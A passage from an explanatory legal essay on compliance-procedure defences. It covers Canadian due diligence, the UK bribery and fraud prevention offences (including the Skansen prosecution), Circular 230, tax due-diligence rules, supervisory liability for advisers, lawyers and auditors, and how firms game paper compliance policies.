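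Each of these American defences applies to one statute or rule, but Canada has a general defence, which its Supreme Court created in a pollution case. The city of Sault Ste. Marie hired a company to dispose of its garbage. The company covered a group of freshwater springs with fill and piled the garbage on top. The mound came to within twenty feet of a creek and polluted it. Ontario law made it an offence to discharge polluting material into water, or to cause or permit its discharge. A court convicted the company, and prosecutors also charged the city. Five courts considered the city's case before it reached the Supreme Court.

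In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada divided offences into three classes. For true crimes, the prosecution must prove a guilty mind. For "absolute liability" offences, taking care is no defence, and a court should recognise such an offence only where the legislature has made that clear. Most "public welfare" offences, such as pollution, traffic violations and the sale of impure food, fall into a middle class that Canadian courts call "strict liability". For these, the prosecution must prove the forbidden act beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant can then avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable care. The Canadian labels differ from those used in most other countries.

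The court reasoned that prosecutors could almost never prove wrongful intent in regulatory cases, but that convicting people who had taken every reasonable precaution was unjust and probably useless. LawNow quotes Justice Dickson's argument that nothing showed removing the excuse makes people more careful. Someone who already takes every reasonable measure has little reason to do more if no amount of care will count as a defence. The city had offered no evidence of its diligence because nobody had known the defence existed, and the court ordered a new trial.

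According to Justice Dickson, in a passage quoted in Alexi's *The defence of a corporation*, an employer whose employee commits the offence must show that it set up "a proper system" to prevent the offence and took reasonable steps to ensure that the system worked. For a company, the care must come from the people who are its directing mind and will. This is close to the House of Lords' approach in *Tesco*, where a branch manager's carelessness did not count against a company that had supervised him properly. Due diligence still demands a lot of the company. In *R. v. Courtaulds Fibres Canada* (1992), an Ontario judge said that it does not require superhuman efforts but does require alertness and prompt, continuing action.

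### Failing to prevent bribery and fraud in Britain

The UK has a similar defence for much more serious wrongdoing. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone associated with it, such as an employee or agent, bribes another person to win business or an advantage for it. Unlike a Canadian polluter, the company is answering for someone else's deliberate crime. It has a defence if it had "adequate procedures" to prevent such bribery. As in Canada, it must prove this on the balance of probabilities, according to Clifford Chance's *First contested prosecution for failure to prevent bribery* (2018).

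Skansen Interiors, a London office-refurbishment contractor with about 30 staff, was the first company to put this defence to a jury. The fullest account comes from its own lawyers, Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson, in *The Jury is Out on Compliance in the First Test*. In 2013 Skansen won two contracts worth £6 million. Its managing director had agreed to pay a project manager at the firm running the tenders, and Skansen paid him £10,000 through a company set up to receive the money, against invoices for surveys and consultancy that nobody had done. When someone questioned how the company had booked the invoices, the managers involved told the accounts team to move them to a code for overseas subsistence.

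A new chief executive arrived in January 2014, grew suspicious and started an investigation. He found no anti-bribery policy, so he introduced one. The managing director agreed to it, but a few days later tried to pay the project manager another £29,000. The company stopped that payment, dismissed him and reported the affair to the police, who charged the company as well as the two men.

Skansen argued that a business in a single open-plan room, smaller than the courtroom, did not need elaborate controls, and that staff did not need a detailed policy to know that they should not pay bribes. Its older policies required honest dealing with third parties, and a laminated copy of one hung on the office walls. More than one person had to approve each invoice, and its contracts banned bribery. Skansen also pointed out that it had stopped the largest payment. Freeths' *Inadequacy of adequate procedures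 under Bribery Act* adds the argument that no reasonable step could have stopped such a senior rogue individual.

The prosecution replied that Skansen had few records of promoting compliance, had not checked whether staff read its policies, and had made nobody responsible for preventing bribery. It had done nothing in response to the Bribery Act itself. The prosecution contrasted this with the new chief executive, who emailed the anti-bribery policy to everyone and recorded their agreement to it. Skansen also had no documented way for staff to raise concerns about senior managers without going through those managers, though the prosecution put less weight on this.

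The jury convicted Skansen on 21 February 2018, according to Simmons & Simmons' *First contested UK prosecution for failing to prevent bribery leads to conviction* (2018). The company had been dormant since 2014 and had no assets, so the judge could only give it an absolute discharge, which carries no punishment.

Because juries give no reasons, nobody knows which failing mattered most, and the verdict binds no other court. Barry and Richard (2018), in *Killing a corpse and a shot in the foot*, doubted that the case set any precedent. The facts suggest why general honesty policies were weak evidence. The invoice system raised a query, but the people answering it were paying the bribes, and a junior clerk had nowhere else to take it. The payment that Skansen stopped was better evidence of the new chief executive's vigilance than of the strength of the controls, which had let the first £10,000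 through.

The UK extended the model to fraud in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation has been guilty of an offence if an associated person commits a listed fraud intending to benefit the organisation. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of these thresholds: more than £36 million in turnover, more than £18 million in assets and more than 250 employees. It has a defence if its prevention procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances, or if it was not reasonable to expect it to have any.

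The new offence covers situations that have little in common with a bribe in an envelope. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) imagines a listed company that uses generative AI to draft a results announcement. The draft states that the company has won a profitable contract. The finance director knows that nobody has signed it yet but approves the text, hoping to lift the share price and expecting to blame the software if anyone complains. The firm suggests that the Serious Fraud Office, which investigates major fraud in most of the UK, might then ask three things:

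- whether the company had identified AI-written public statements as a fraud risk;
- who approved them and with what training;
- what checks it required before release.

A good general anti-fraud policy would answer none of these.

Beyond the quality of their procedures, firms have to prove different things under each defence:

| Defence | What else the firm must prove | Who can spoil the defence |
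|---|---|---|
| US debt collection | The violation was unintentional and came from a genuine error | Anyone whose intentional violation counts as the firm's |
| US do-not-call | The violation resulted from error | The regulation does not specify |
| US insider trading (firms) | The person who decided to trade did not know the inside information | That person |
| Canadian due diligence | Nothing further | The directing minds, if they failed to take care |
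| UK bribery and fraud | Nothing further | Nobody automatically, though a senior culprit makes the procedures look weak |

The last row shows why Skansen could rely on its procedures even though its managing director had paid the bribe. The ordinary bribery offence has no procedures defence, but Qureshi and colleagues note that prosecutors did not use it, although they could have argued under it that the director's guilt was the company's own.

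### What tribunals look for

No court has laid down a complete list of what makes procedures reasonable. The Eleventh Circuit searched the debt-collection cases for one in *Owen*, found none and declined to write its own. Government guidance fills part of the gap. The Home Office's guidance on the fraud offence sets out six principles, and the Ministry of Justice's older guidance on bribery uses essentially the same ones:

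- commitment from the top of the organisation;
- risk assessment;
- prevention procedures in proportion to the risk;
- due diligence on the people who act for the organisation;
- communication, including training;
- monitoring and review.

The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, revised in September 2024, sets out three questions for prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek: whether the compliance programme is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice. The guidance creates no defence, but it separates three ways a programme can fail, and a company that can answer all three questions has most of the evidence that a procedures defence requires.

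Whether the procedures fit the specific risk has decided more of these cases than any other factor. Receivables lost because its training did not cover an unread fax inbox, and MED-1 won because its instructions covered how to route faxes. In *Leeb v. Nationwide Credit Corp.* (2015), the Seventh Circuit rejected a "thinly specified" policy that barred an action without telling staff what to do instead. A firm has to work out what could go wrong before it can design procedures that fit, so the Home Office warns that failing to carry out any risk assessment will rarely be reasonable.

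How much a firm must spend depends on the size of the risk and the cost of the precaution. In *Hyman v. Tate* (2004), a debt collector wrote to someone who was bankrupt. Only 0.01 percent of the accounts it received involved bankruptcy, and ordering a credit report on every account would have cost $1.5 million a year. The Seventh Circuit found the collector's procedures sufficient without the reports. A small firm can argue that it needs fewer procedures than a large one, but Skansen's jury evidently did not accept that a firm of 30 people in one room could do without any aimed at bribery. Several measures the prosecution said were missing, such as a named person in charge and an email to staff, would have cost very little.

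Training is the easiest element to prove and probably the easiest to overvalue. It helped the collector in *Wilhelm* because it taught staff how to avoid the error that occurred, but general sessions on the law did little to help Receivables. Who is trained also matters, and WilmerHale argues that senior managers who approve AI-written statements need training.

Monitoring shows whether staff follow their training, and discipline gives them a reason to follow it. Dish Network, a satellite-television company, used neither with Satellite Systems Network, a marketing firm that made sales calls on its behalf. Dish's contract required the marketers to obey the law, and Dish occasionally warned them to do so. In 2009 it had also promised 46 state attorneys general that it would enforce the telemarketing rules. The marketers made tens of thousands of calls to registered numbers in little more than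 a year.

In *Krakauer v. Dish Network, L.L.C.* (2019), the Fourth Circuit upheld an award of more than $61 million. The jury had awarded $400 a call, and the judge tripled this after finding that the violations were wilful and knowing. The Fourth Circuit agreed that negligence would not justify tripling, but Dish had repeatedly learned of violations and ignored them, and even a cursory check would have revealed how many there were. Receivables lost a defence because its procedures were weak, while Dish's failure to act on known violations also helped to prove that it was wilful.

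A firm's response to earlier failures can matter more than the rules it began with. Correction does not excuse the violation that prompted it. In *Reichert v. National Credit Systems* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a collector may not wait for a creditor to make a mistake before introducing procedures to prevent a repeat. But if something similar happens again, a firm that has fixed the cause is in a much better position than one that knew the cause and did nothing, which will struggle to call the new violation an error.

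Finally, tribunals ask whether the lapse was isolated. One misdirected fax among six looked like a slip, whereas Receivables would have missed every dispute sent to its dead inbox. Some regulations set a tolerated failure rate in advance. Telemarketers may abandon up to 3 percent of the calls that people answer in a 30-day period of a campaign. A call counts as abandoned if no sales representative comes on the line within two seconds. The same regulation sets no such percentage for calls to registered numbers, and the business has to explain each violation as an error. A low failure rate is therefore useful evidence but seldom a defence on its own, and a firm can prove its rate only if it has tracked it.

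### Industry custom and hindsight

A firm accused of having poor procedures often replies that its competitors do no better. The classic answer comes from a 1932 US appeals court decision, *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs that heard them took shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, although a reliable set was cheap.

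Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but held that it does not define reasonable care. A whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a new precaution, and courts must decide what was required. The tugs were unseaworthy without radios, whatever other owners did. If custom settled the matter, firms in the same industry, under similar pressure to save money, could lower the legal standard by all doing less. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned similarly in *Owen* that if a form contract were enough to protect a collector, competitors with real controls would have a reason to scrap them.

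The reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, which did not involve a statutory procedures defence, also applies wherever a law requires "reasonable" procedures without defining them by common practice. Industry custom is still evidence, but it counts more heavily against a firm that falls short of it than for a firm that follows it. Under the US sentencing guidelines, failing to follow applicable industry practice weighs against a finding that a compliance programme was effective, but following it does not guarantee that finding. A firm does not have to be ahead of its industry, since the Seventh Circuit rejected a state-of-the-art standard in the debt-collection cases. A court is most likely to require a precaution that the industry has not yet adopted when it is cheap, proven and aimed at a serious danger.

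Hindsight creates the opposite danger of asking too much of firms. A firm raises a procedures defence only when something has gone wrong, so if the violation proved that the procedures were inadequate, the defence could never succeed. The word "adequate" in the Bribery Act encourages that mistake. In 2019 a House of Lords committee recommended clarifying in the official guidance that "adequate" means nothing stricter than "reasonable in all the circumstances". The Justice Department likewise tells prosecutors that misconduct does not by itself show that a programme was ineffective.

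A firm's procedures should be judged by what a sensible firm would have done with the information available before the violation. In a bribery case, the company must show that it had adequate procedures when the bribery took place (Taylor Wessing, 2018). It therefore cannot rely on improvements it made later. Skansen adopted its anti-bribery policy after its first £10,000 in bribes, so the policy could not excuse them.

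Later improvements can still hurt a firm, because they show a tribunal how easy it would have been to do better. Skansen's prosecutors used the new chief executive's email in this way. US federal courts generally do not allow evidence of later safety measures as proof of negligence or other culpable conduct, partly because allowing it would discourage firms from fixing problems. The prosecutors' comparison was fair to the extent that an email was as easy to send in 2013 as in 2014, but unfair if the company could not have seen the need for one without knowing about the bribes.

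### What the tax firm could prove

Suppose the tax law excused any firm that proved it had maintained procedures reasonably adapted to avoid missing eligibility checks. The firm that trained its preparers, reviewed their files and still missed three checks would probably win. That firm resembles MED-1, whose instructions would have worked if the receptionist had followed them. Its case would be weaker if it had missed all three checks because a software update removed the reminder. The regulator would ask whether anyone tested the software after updates, much as the Seventh Circuit asked what Receivables had done about faxes after it stopped reading them.

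A defence modelled on the debt-collection law would fail for the firm whose office head ordered preparers to skip the checks, if his intention counted as the firm's. Under a defence modelled on the UK offences, the firm could still argue that its procedures were reasonable. It would need to explain convincingly how a junior employee could have reported the order to someone above the office head, a problem that Skansen's accounts team also faced.

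The firm that never enforced its policy would have the most trouble showing that its lapse was isolated, because it never looked for others. If 300 of its 1,000 files had lacked the check, a reviewer who pulled ten at random would have had about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only three had lacked it, the chance would have been about 3 percent. A tribunal could not reasonably blame the firm if a ten-file review had missed three slips, but it could blame the firm for omitting a review that would almost certainly have revealed a problem affecting 300 files.

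## Firm-wide policies in professional-conduct rules

Reviewing ten files takes little work, but somebody at the tax firm has to be responsible for doing it. Most procedures defences let the firm decide who that is. But professional regulators, who can end the careers of accountants, lawyers and auditors, often specify in their rules which individuals must set up the firm's procedures and make sure that staff follow them.

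Practitioners are responsible for their own work, and supervisors for taking reasonable care over the work of others. If the regulator has power over firms, the firm is usually responsible for what its management knew or failed to set up. A policy that protects one of these parties may not protect the others.

### Tax practice under Circular 230

Circular 230 is the US Treasury's rulebook for people who represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Most are lawyers, accountants or enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the IRS). Its published text allows the Treasury to reprimand them publicly, suspend them or disbar them. The D.C. Circuit held in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) that the IRS could not regulate people who only prepare returns, so we assume that the tax firm's preparers are accountants who also represent clients.

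For many years the rules dealt almost entirely with individuals. In 2004, according to The Tax Adviser (2015), Congress allowed penalties against a practitioner's employer. The IRS responded in 2005 with section 10.36, which at first covered only firms' procedures for certain formal opinions. The Treasury Department's *Regulations Governing Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service* (2014) extended it to the rest of a firm's tax practice.

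Section 10.36 now requires whoever has principal authority over that practice to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm has adequate procedures for complying with Circular 230. If the firm puts nobody in charge, the IRS may choose the responsible person itself. Bad procedures are not enough for discipline, because someone at the firm must also have engaged in a pattern or practice of breaking the rules. The manager must then have done one of these things through wilfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence:

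- failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm had adequate procedures;
- failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that staff followed them;
- failed to act promptly to correct a pattern of violations that the manager knew or should have known about.

A manager whose staff ignore a good manual can therefore be disciplined, but only if violations have become a pattern. As long as staff follow the rules, a manager cannot be disciplined for having no procedures.

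Section 10.52 of Circular 230 makes a wilful violation of any of the circular's rules punishable, except for a section of recommended best practices. Recklessness or gross incompetence is enough only for violations of four sections, which cover positions taken on tax returns, competence, firm procedures and written advice. Recklessness here means an extreme departure from ordinary care. Gross incompetence includes gross indifference, grossly inadequate preparation and a consistent failure to meet obligations to clients.

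The general duty of diligence in preparing returns is not among the four. A preparer who carelessly forgets an eligibility check may have breached that duty, but the IRS cannot discipline her for it unless she did so wilfully. Circular 230 does not define "wilfully", and judges in these cases have generally used the meaning from criminal tax law, which is the violation of a known legal duty. Her manager, however, can be disciplined for recklessness. The lower standard is understandable, because managers seldom intend their procedures to fail and could rarely be disciplined under a rule that required wilfulness.

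A practitioner who relies on someone else's work is also presumed diligent under section 10.22(b) if she used reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. Stricter rules on return positions and written advice override this presumption.

Under Circular 230, the Treasury may impose a monetary penalty on a firm if a practitioner committed a punishable violation on the firm's behalf and the firm knew or reasonably should have known about it. This is the only sanction the firm faces, and it cannot exceed the gross income from the misconduct. Circular 230 does not make having compliance procedures a defence, but a firm that reviews its files can argue that it had no reason to know about a violation its reviews missed.

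The IRS (2024) proposed amendments to Circular 230 in December 2024. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *IRS Proposes Changes to Circular 230* (2024), they would remove the provisions on registered return preparers, rewrite the rules on contingent fees and require practitioners to be competent with the technology of tax practice. Most of the amendments would take effect 30 days after a final version is published, and there is no sign that one has been. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations subject to sanction* still showed section 10.52 in its 2007 form on 9 February 2026.

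At the tax firm, three missing checks in 1,000 files are unlikely to amount to a pattern, so the partner in charge would probably escape discipline under section 10.36 even if nobody had ever enforced the policy. Three hundred missing checks would be a pattern, and the IRS could ask whether he was reckless in failing to look. The partner who knew about the three files and let the returns go out may have wilfully violated his own duty of diligence in approving and filing returns. Section 10.36 does not protect him from that charge because it concerns his supervision of other people.

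### An exception for isolated slips

US tax law has an unusually clear policy-based exception to the due-diligence rule on which the tax-firm example is modelled. A preparer who determines that a client qualifies for certain credits must complete an IRS checklist, work out the credit, ask further questions if the client's information looks wrong, and keep the records for three years. Section 6695(g) of the Internal Revenue Code sets a penalty of $500 for each failure, before adjustment for inflation, and the IRS does not have to prove wilfulness.

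Treasury Regulation section 1.6695-2(d) excuses a preparer who can demonstrate three things to the satisfaction of the IRS:

- the normal office procedures were reasonably designed to ensure compliance;
- the office routinely followed them;
- the failure on this particular return was isolated and inadvertent.

This defence is more specific than the debt collectors', because the preparer must show both that the office normally followed its procedures and that the lapse was unusual.

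The exception protects the preparer, not the firm. Paragraph (c) of the same regulation sets a separate test for firms. A firm owes a penalty only if it employs a preparer who is subject to one and at least one of three further conditions applies: principal management took part in the failure or knew of it before the return was filed, the firm lacked reasonable procedures, or it disregarded its own procedures through wilfulness, recklessness or gross indifference. Principal management includes the management of a branch office, so the office head who ordered his preparers to skip the checks would expose the whole firm to a penalty. The three conditions closely match those in the parallel rule on unreasonable tax positions in the Code of Federal Regulations.

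If the tax firm trained its preparers and reviewed their files, the three slips seem to be what this exception was meant to cover. The 997 complete files show that the office routinely followed its procedures. The result could change if one preparer made all three slips and had handled only ten of the files, because her failure rate would be 30 percent and the IRS could reasonably deny that any of the three was isolated.

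The firm that never enforced its policy has a surprisingly strong defence, because the regulation's test is whether the office followed its procedures, regardless of why. The inspector's count shows that conscientious preparers completed 997 files, which is evidence of compliance that the firm never collected itself. The IRS's best argument is that procedures without any review were not reasonably designed. If that argument fails, the preparers are excused, and the firm owes nothing because its penalty depends on theirs.

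When a partner knew about the missing checks, the outcome depends on whose failure it was. If the partner signed the returns and was the preparer responsible for them, he cannot call the omission inadvertent. If another preparer signed them after honestly forgetting the checks, she may still qualify. Read literally, the regulation would then excuse the firm too, despite the partner's knowledge, because no employee would be subject to a penalty. The IRS would presumably reply that an omission stops being inadvertent once a partner has noticed it and decided to file anyway. That result is more sensible, but the regulation does not state it explicitly.

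### Supervisors of investment advisers

The Investment Advisers Act lets the SEC sanction someone who failed reasonably to supervise a person who then violated the securities laws. The SEC need not show that the supervisor acted wilfully, even in the weak sense that securities law gives the word. As ThinkAdvisor's *How to Avoid Failure to Supervise* (2017) points out, section 203(e)(6) does not define a failure to supervise and instead describes what is not one. Nobody has failed to supervise if two conditions hold:

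- there were procedures, and a system for applying them, that would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable;
- the person reasonably carried out their own duties under that system and had no reasonable cause to believe that others were not complying with it.

This safe harbour can protect the advisory firm as well as an individual supervisor, but not the employee who committed the violation. The words "as far as practicable" mean that a good system can qualify even if somebody evaded it.

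A supervisor loses this protection on gaining reasonable cause to believe that people are not following the procedures, so a credible warning can be enough to end it. Hedge Fund Law Report's *Advisers Must Act on Red Flags to Avoid SEC Claims* describes a settlement with a firm whose representative had been "cherry picking", which usually means waiting to see which trades are profitable and then allocating those to favoured accounts. The SEC said that a compliance consultant and the firm's broker had each alerted the firm to irregularities, and that the firm had not acted promptly. Hedge Fund Law Report's *Advisers Must Thoroughly Investigate Client Complaints to Avoid Claims* describes another case, in which the warnings were two client complaints.

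The case of Theodore Urban suggests that a supervisor who uses the firm's procedures has a better chance of a successful defence. Urban was general counsel of the brokerage Ferris, Baker Watts when a broker there, Stephen Glantz, broke the securities laws. In 2009 the SEC's enforcement staff accused Urban of failing to supervise him. Kelley Drye's *Doing the Right Thing Finally Pays Off for General Counsel of Broker-Dealer* reports that the SEC's chief administrative law judge found that Urban was Glantz's supervisor, although Glantz was not in his chain of command. She also found that Urban had acted reasonably. He had looked into the compliance department's concerns, recommended that the firm dismiss Glantz, and relied on a senior sales executive's promise to watch Glantz closely.

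Although the firm's procedures did not stop Glantz, they helped Urban because he had used them and could show what he did, which is close to the second condition of the safe harbour. The case is a weak precedent because the commissioners who reviewed it in 2012 split evenly and dismissed it, leaving the judge's findings without legal effect.

The finding that Urban was a supervisor alarmed compliance lawyers because it suggested that advising on a problem employee could make them responsible for him. Catalano, a lawyer writing on the history of supervisory liability, argues that Congress meant to give brokerages themselves clear supervisory duties. In his view, regulators replaced those duties with a makeshift duty on individuals, which weakened oversight by firms.

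### Lawyers

Most US states have adopted the American Bar Association's Model Rules in some form. Rule 5.1 requires partners and other managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that its lawyers obey the rules. It also requires a lawyer who directly supervises another to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other complies. Rule 5.3 imposes matching duties on lawyers who manage or supervise paralegals, bookkeepers and other non-lawyers. These duties concern the supervisor's own efforts, and in principle a partner can breach them before any client suffers, unlike a manager under section 10.36.

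A lawyer is also responsible for someone else's violation if the lawyer orders or knowingly ratifies it. So is a manager or direct supervisor who learns of the violation in time to avoid or reduce the harm but fails to take reasonable action. Knowledge here means actual knowledge, though a tribunal may infer it from the circumstances.

Under the official comments, the measures required depend on the firm's size and nature. Informal supervision and periodic review are ordinarily enough in a small firm of experienced lawyers. This is more lenient than the jury was with Skansen. Most states discipline only individual lawyers, so a sound policy mainly protects the partners who run the firm. New York and New Jersey also apply the supervisory duty to law firms.

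*Matter of Galasso* (2012) shows how little protection a partner gets from procedures that put too much trust in one person. Anthony Galasso kept the books at his brother Peter's New York law firm. He stole millions of dollars of clients' money and used false bank statements to hide it. Peter did not know about the thefts, which was a defence to stealing the money, but New York's highest court still upheld the finding that he had failed to supervise his brother. He had set up the firm's bookkeeping in a way that gave Anthony control over the accounts, and he had not checked them well enough to notice the thefts.

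Rule 5.2 gives junior lawyers some protection. Following orders is no excuse, but a junior does not violate the rules by acting on a supervisor's reasonable resolution of an arguable question. If the tax firm were a law firm, the rule would protect the preparers who followed its policy of reusing last year's eligibility checks only if the question was arguable and the partners' reading was reasonable.

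### Auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of public-company auditors, has gone furthest in making a firm-wide system a duty in itself. Its quality-control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026. The SEC approved the standard by three votes to two in September 2024 (Bramwell, 2024, *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*). The PCAOB (2025) then postponed it for a year to give firms more time. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) cut back several of the standard's requirements, and the SEC approved the changes on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

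The PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* (2024) requires a firm to identify risks to the quality of its work every year, design responses to them, monitor whether those responses work and fix any that do not. The standard prescribes some responses but states that these alone will not be sufficient. A firm therefore has much less certainty than under the do-not-call rules, where it can follow a list of steps.

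The system has to provide "reasonable assurance" that the firm's audits comply with the rules. The standard describes this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, so a single bad audit does not prove that the system was defective. The PCAOB's *QC 1000 Questions and Answers* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who breaks the rules on independence from clients. Such a violation is always a deficiency in the audit, but its nature determines whether it is also a deficiency in the firm's system. A good system may protect the firm from a finding that the system was deficient, but the firm still has to answer for the bad audit.

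Some of the September amendments make a finding against the system less likely. When several controls address the same risk, a firm can now consider the ones that worked before deciding whether its system was deficient. A firm that finds a flaw in one audit must look for similar flaws in other audits only if the flaw led to, or could have led to, too little evidence for the audit's conclusion or a wrong overall conclusion. This saves effort on trivial errors, but some firms will know less about how common their errors are.

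Individuals are more exposed. The firm's chief executive is ultimately accountable for the system and must certify the annual report on it to the PCAOB. Everyone who helps design or run the system must use due professional care, so carelessness can breach the standard. The PCAOB has also made it easier to discipline people who contribute to a firm's violation. Its rule used to require at least recklessness, but the board adopted a proposal to reduce this to negligence in June 2024, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). CAQ (2024), an industry group, analysed the responses to that proposal. Peirce (2024), an SEC commissioner who opposed QC 1000, warned that unclear personal liability might put people off leadership roles. *Impending Quality Control Standards Pose Risks For Auditors*, by the law firm King & Spalding, likewise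 advises auditors to consider the potential liability that comes with an assigned role.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, gives audit supervisors a safe harbour. It closely follows the one for investment advisers, but the procedures must also comply with the PCAOB's rules. Once QC 1000, the PCAOB's new quality-control standard, takes effect, supervisors may lose the safe harbour through no fault of their own if their firm's system falls short of the standard. The safe harbour protects people who work for the firm, but not the firm itself. The Act also reserves the heaviest sanctions, such as suspensions and larger fines, for intentional, knowing or reckless violations and for repeated negligence, so a firm or supervisor who was careless once can expect a lighter sanction.

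The most disputed of the September amendments removed a rule that would have required firms auditing more than 100 companies to have at least one independent person evaluate their main judgments about their own quality-control systems. Ho, in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, reports the chairman's argument that the firm would choose the reviewer, pay them and be able to remove them, so the reviewer might protect the relationship instead of challenging the firm.

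Jeffrey Mahoney, a member of the PCAOB's investor advisory group, had argued that some independent challenge was critical and that the board had overstated its cost. One board member would have preferred to consider keeping the requirement for the five firms that audit more than 500 companies. The chairman's criticism is a good reason to have someone else control the reviewer's appointment, but a weaker one for having no reviewer. The chairman replied that such arrangements would be hard to create for private firms. After the change, a firm's evaluation of its own system reaches the PCAOB without that independent review.

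### What a supervisor has to know

The rules differ in whom a good policy protects, and in how much that person can know before losing the protection.

| Rule | Whom a sound policy can protect | What removes the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Circular 230, section 10.36 | Managers of the tax practice | They knew or should have known of a pattern of violations and recklessly failed to correct it |
| Tax due-diligence exception, paragraph (d) | The individual preparer | The preparer knew the check was missing |
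| Tax due-diligence rule, paragraph (c) | The firm | Its principal management knew before filing |
| Investment Advisers Act | The firm and its supervisors | They had reasonable cause to believe that staff were not following the procedures |
| Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 | Managing and supervising lawyers | They knew of the violation in time to limit the harm and did not act |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, with QC 1000 | Supervisors of auditors | They had reasonable cause to believe that staff were not following the procedures |

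Suppose a preparer at the tax firm tells a partner that colleagues are skipping eligibility checks, and the partner does nothing. Under a rule worded like the one for investment advisers, the partner loses the safe harbour if the warning was credible. Under the lawyers' rules, the partner is responsible for the colleagues' violations only if the partner actually knew of them, although ignoring the warning would weaken any claim to have made reasonable efforts to supervise. Under section 10.36, the IRS would still need to show a pattern. If only three of the 1,000 files lacked the check, the partner would probably avoid discipline, even though the warning was true.

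## Policies used as cover for violations

A partner has a reason to avoid hearing a credible warning if hearing it would end the firm's protection. Most of the conditions that tribunals attach to a policy create a similar temptation to meet them only on paper. The result is a paper programme, a written compliance policy that does not govern what the firm does.

### How firms game a policy

The tax firm could replace its rule that preparers must document an eligibility check with an instruction to take "appropriate steps where practicable". No preparer could clearly breach that instruction, so the firm could always report full compliance with its policy. This would gain the firm little, because an inspector checks the files against the law, not the policy. The wording would not support a procedures defence either, as the thin policy in *Leeb* showed.

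Other firms write a clear rule and never enforce it. Benjamin Edwards, a US brokerage, banned its staff from texting about business but had no procedure for checking whether they obeyed, according to Mondaq's *Dance Like No One Is Watching*. The problem surfaced when the firm failed to produce text messages it had been ordered to hand over in an arbitration. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, censured the firm and fined it $750,000. Most defences that rely on a firm's procedures would have failed on the same facts.

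A firm can also enforce its policy while setting targets that staff cannot meet without breaking it. If a proper eligibility check takes 15 minutes and a tax firm demands 30 returns a day from each preparer, the checks alone take seven and a half hours, so the partners never have to tell anyone to skip one. This calculation is the best evidence against the partners. Australia's corporate-culture test fits well because it covers a company that tacitly authorises a violation. Under US vicarious liability, the preparers' own wilfulness would be enough for a finding against the firm.

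Partners who suspect violations may arrange not to learn of them, for example by telling reviewers to report only failure rates above 10 percent. If they already believe that violations are probable, the doctrine of wilful blindness treats them as knowing. If they don't, the regulator has to rely on a lower standard, such as recklessness or a rule about what supervisors should have known. Reporting thresholds are hard to judge because every large firm needs some. A threshold looks like deliberate avoidance if managers raised it after seeing how many cases were reported to them under the old one.

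A firm that shops for a favourable legal opinion will have trouble meeting the conditions for using a lawyer's advice as a defence. If it produces its third opinion in court, it will usually have to reveal the first two.

The partners might instead amend the policy just before it would bind them. Suppose they see in the last week of the filing season that preparers are going to miss hundreds of checks, and they delete the requirement. The law still requires the checks, so every missed one is still a violation. No special doctrine deals with such amendments, but under *Halo* and *SuperValu* courts look at what a defendant believed when it acted, and the timing is strong evidence that the partners understood the rule they were about to break. An honest amendment usually comes with a recorded reason and notice to anyone relying on the old version.

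Vague drafting and late amendment provide more effective cover where the law requires a firm to follow a policy it wrote itself, as some recent AI laws do, because changing the policy can change what counts as a violation.

### A policy as proof of knowledge

A firm that ignores its own policy can be worse off than a firm without one, because the policy helps to prove that the firm knew the rule, as the branch manual did in *Bank of New England*.

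The tax firm's manual shows that the firm knew the rule, but not that anyone knew about the three incomplete files. To prove that, the regulator would also need a complaint, a review report or a witness. It needs less under a recklessness standard. If the firm wrote in its own risk assessment that preparers tend to skip checks late in the season, it knew of the risk, and doing nothing about it starts to look like reckless disregard. Where "wilful" means only intending the act, the policy adds little to the regulator's case.

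Breaking an internal rule is not always evidence of breaking the law, because many firms set stricter rules than the law does to leave a margin for error. If the tax firm requires two people to check each client and the law requires one, a file with a single check violates only the policy. A tribunal that treated that file as evidence of wilfulness would be punishing the firm for setting a stricter rule than the law required.

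Firms might respond by writing less down. A similar worry led the majority in *Kolstad* to protect employers that train their managers. But a firm with no policy is not much safer, since it can still be reckless about an obvious risk and has given up its best evidence of good faith.

### Business messages on private phones

US brokerages must keep their business communications for at least three years, and investment advisers have a similar duty. The law does not forbid staff to use their own phones, but a firm cannot easily keep WhatsApp messages it cannot access. Many firms therefore banned business messages on unapproved apps. Staff still sent them, and sometimes so did the senior people responsible for enforcing the ban.

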